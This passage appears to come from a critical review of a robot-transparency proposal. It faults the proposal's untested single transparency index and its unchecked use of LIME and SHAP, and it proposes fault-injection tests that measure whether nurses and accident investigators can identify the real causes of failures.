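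However, the proposal gives engineers too little guidance. It contains no experiments. Its argument also doesn't refer to any particular law or standard, so an engineer couldn't tell which measure would satisfy which duty. Its specific measures are for system designers and end users, the two groups that robotics research already serves best. It also recommends LIME and SHAP without requiring anyone to check that their explanations are faithful.

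The main practical idea is a "comprehensive transparency index" that would give each robot a score. Farooq and Iqbal don't say how to calculate it, and a single score could hide serious gaps. For example, a robot at level 4 on the IEEE scale for users and level 0 for accident investigators would average 2, the same as a robot at level 2 for both, but only the second would leave investigators any record of an accident. The IEEE standard avoids this by scoring transparency separately for each group.

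The method Love and colleagues used to test HEXAR suggests a better way to turn a governance requirement into an engineering one. A manufacturer could deliberately cause 100 faults in a delivery robot, including some that its designers hadn't anticipated. It could then count how often a nurse identified the real cause from the robot's message, and how often an investigator identified it from the log alone. The two counts would show the manufacturer whether to rewrite the messages or record more data.
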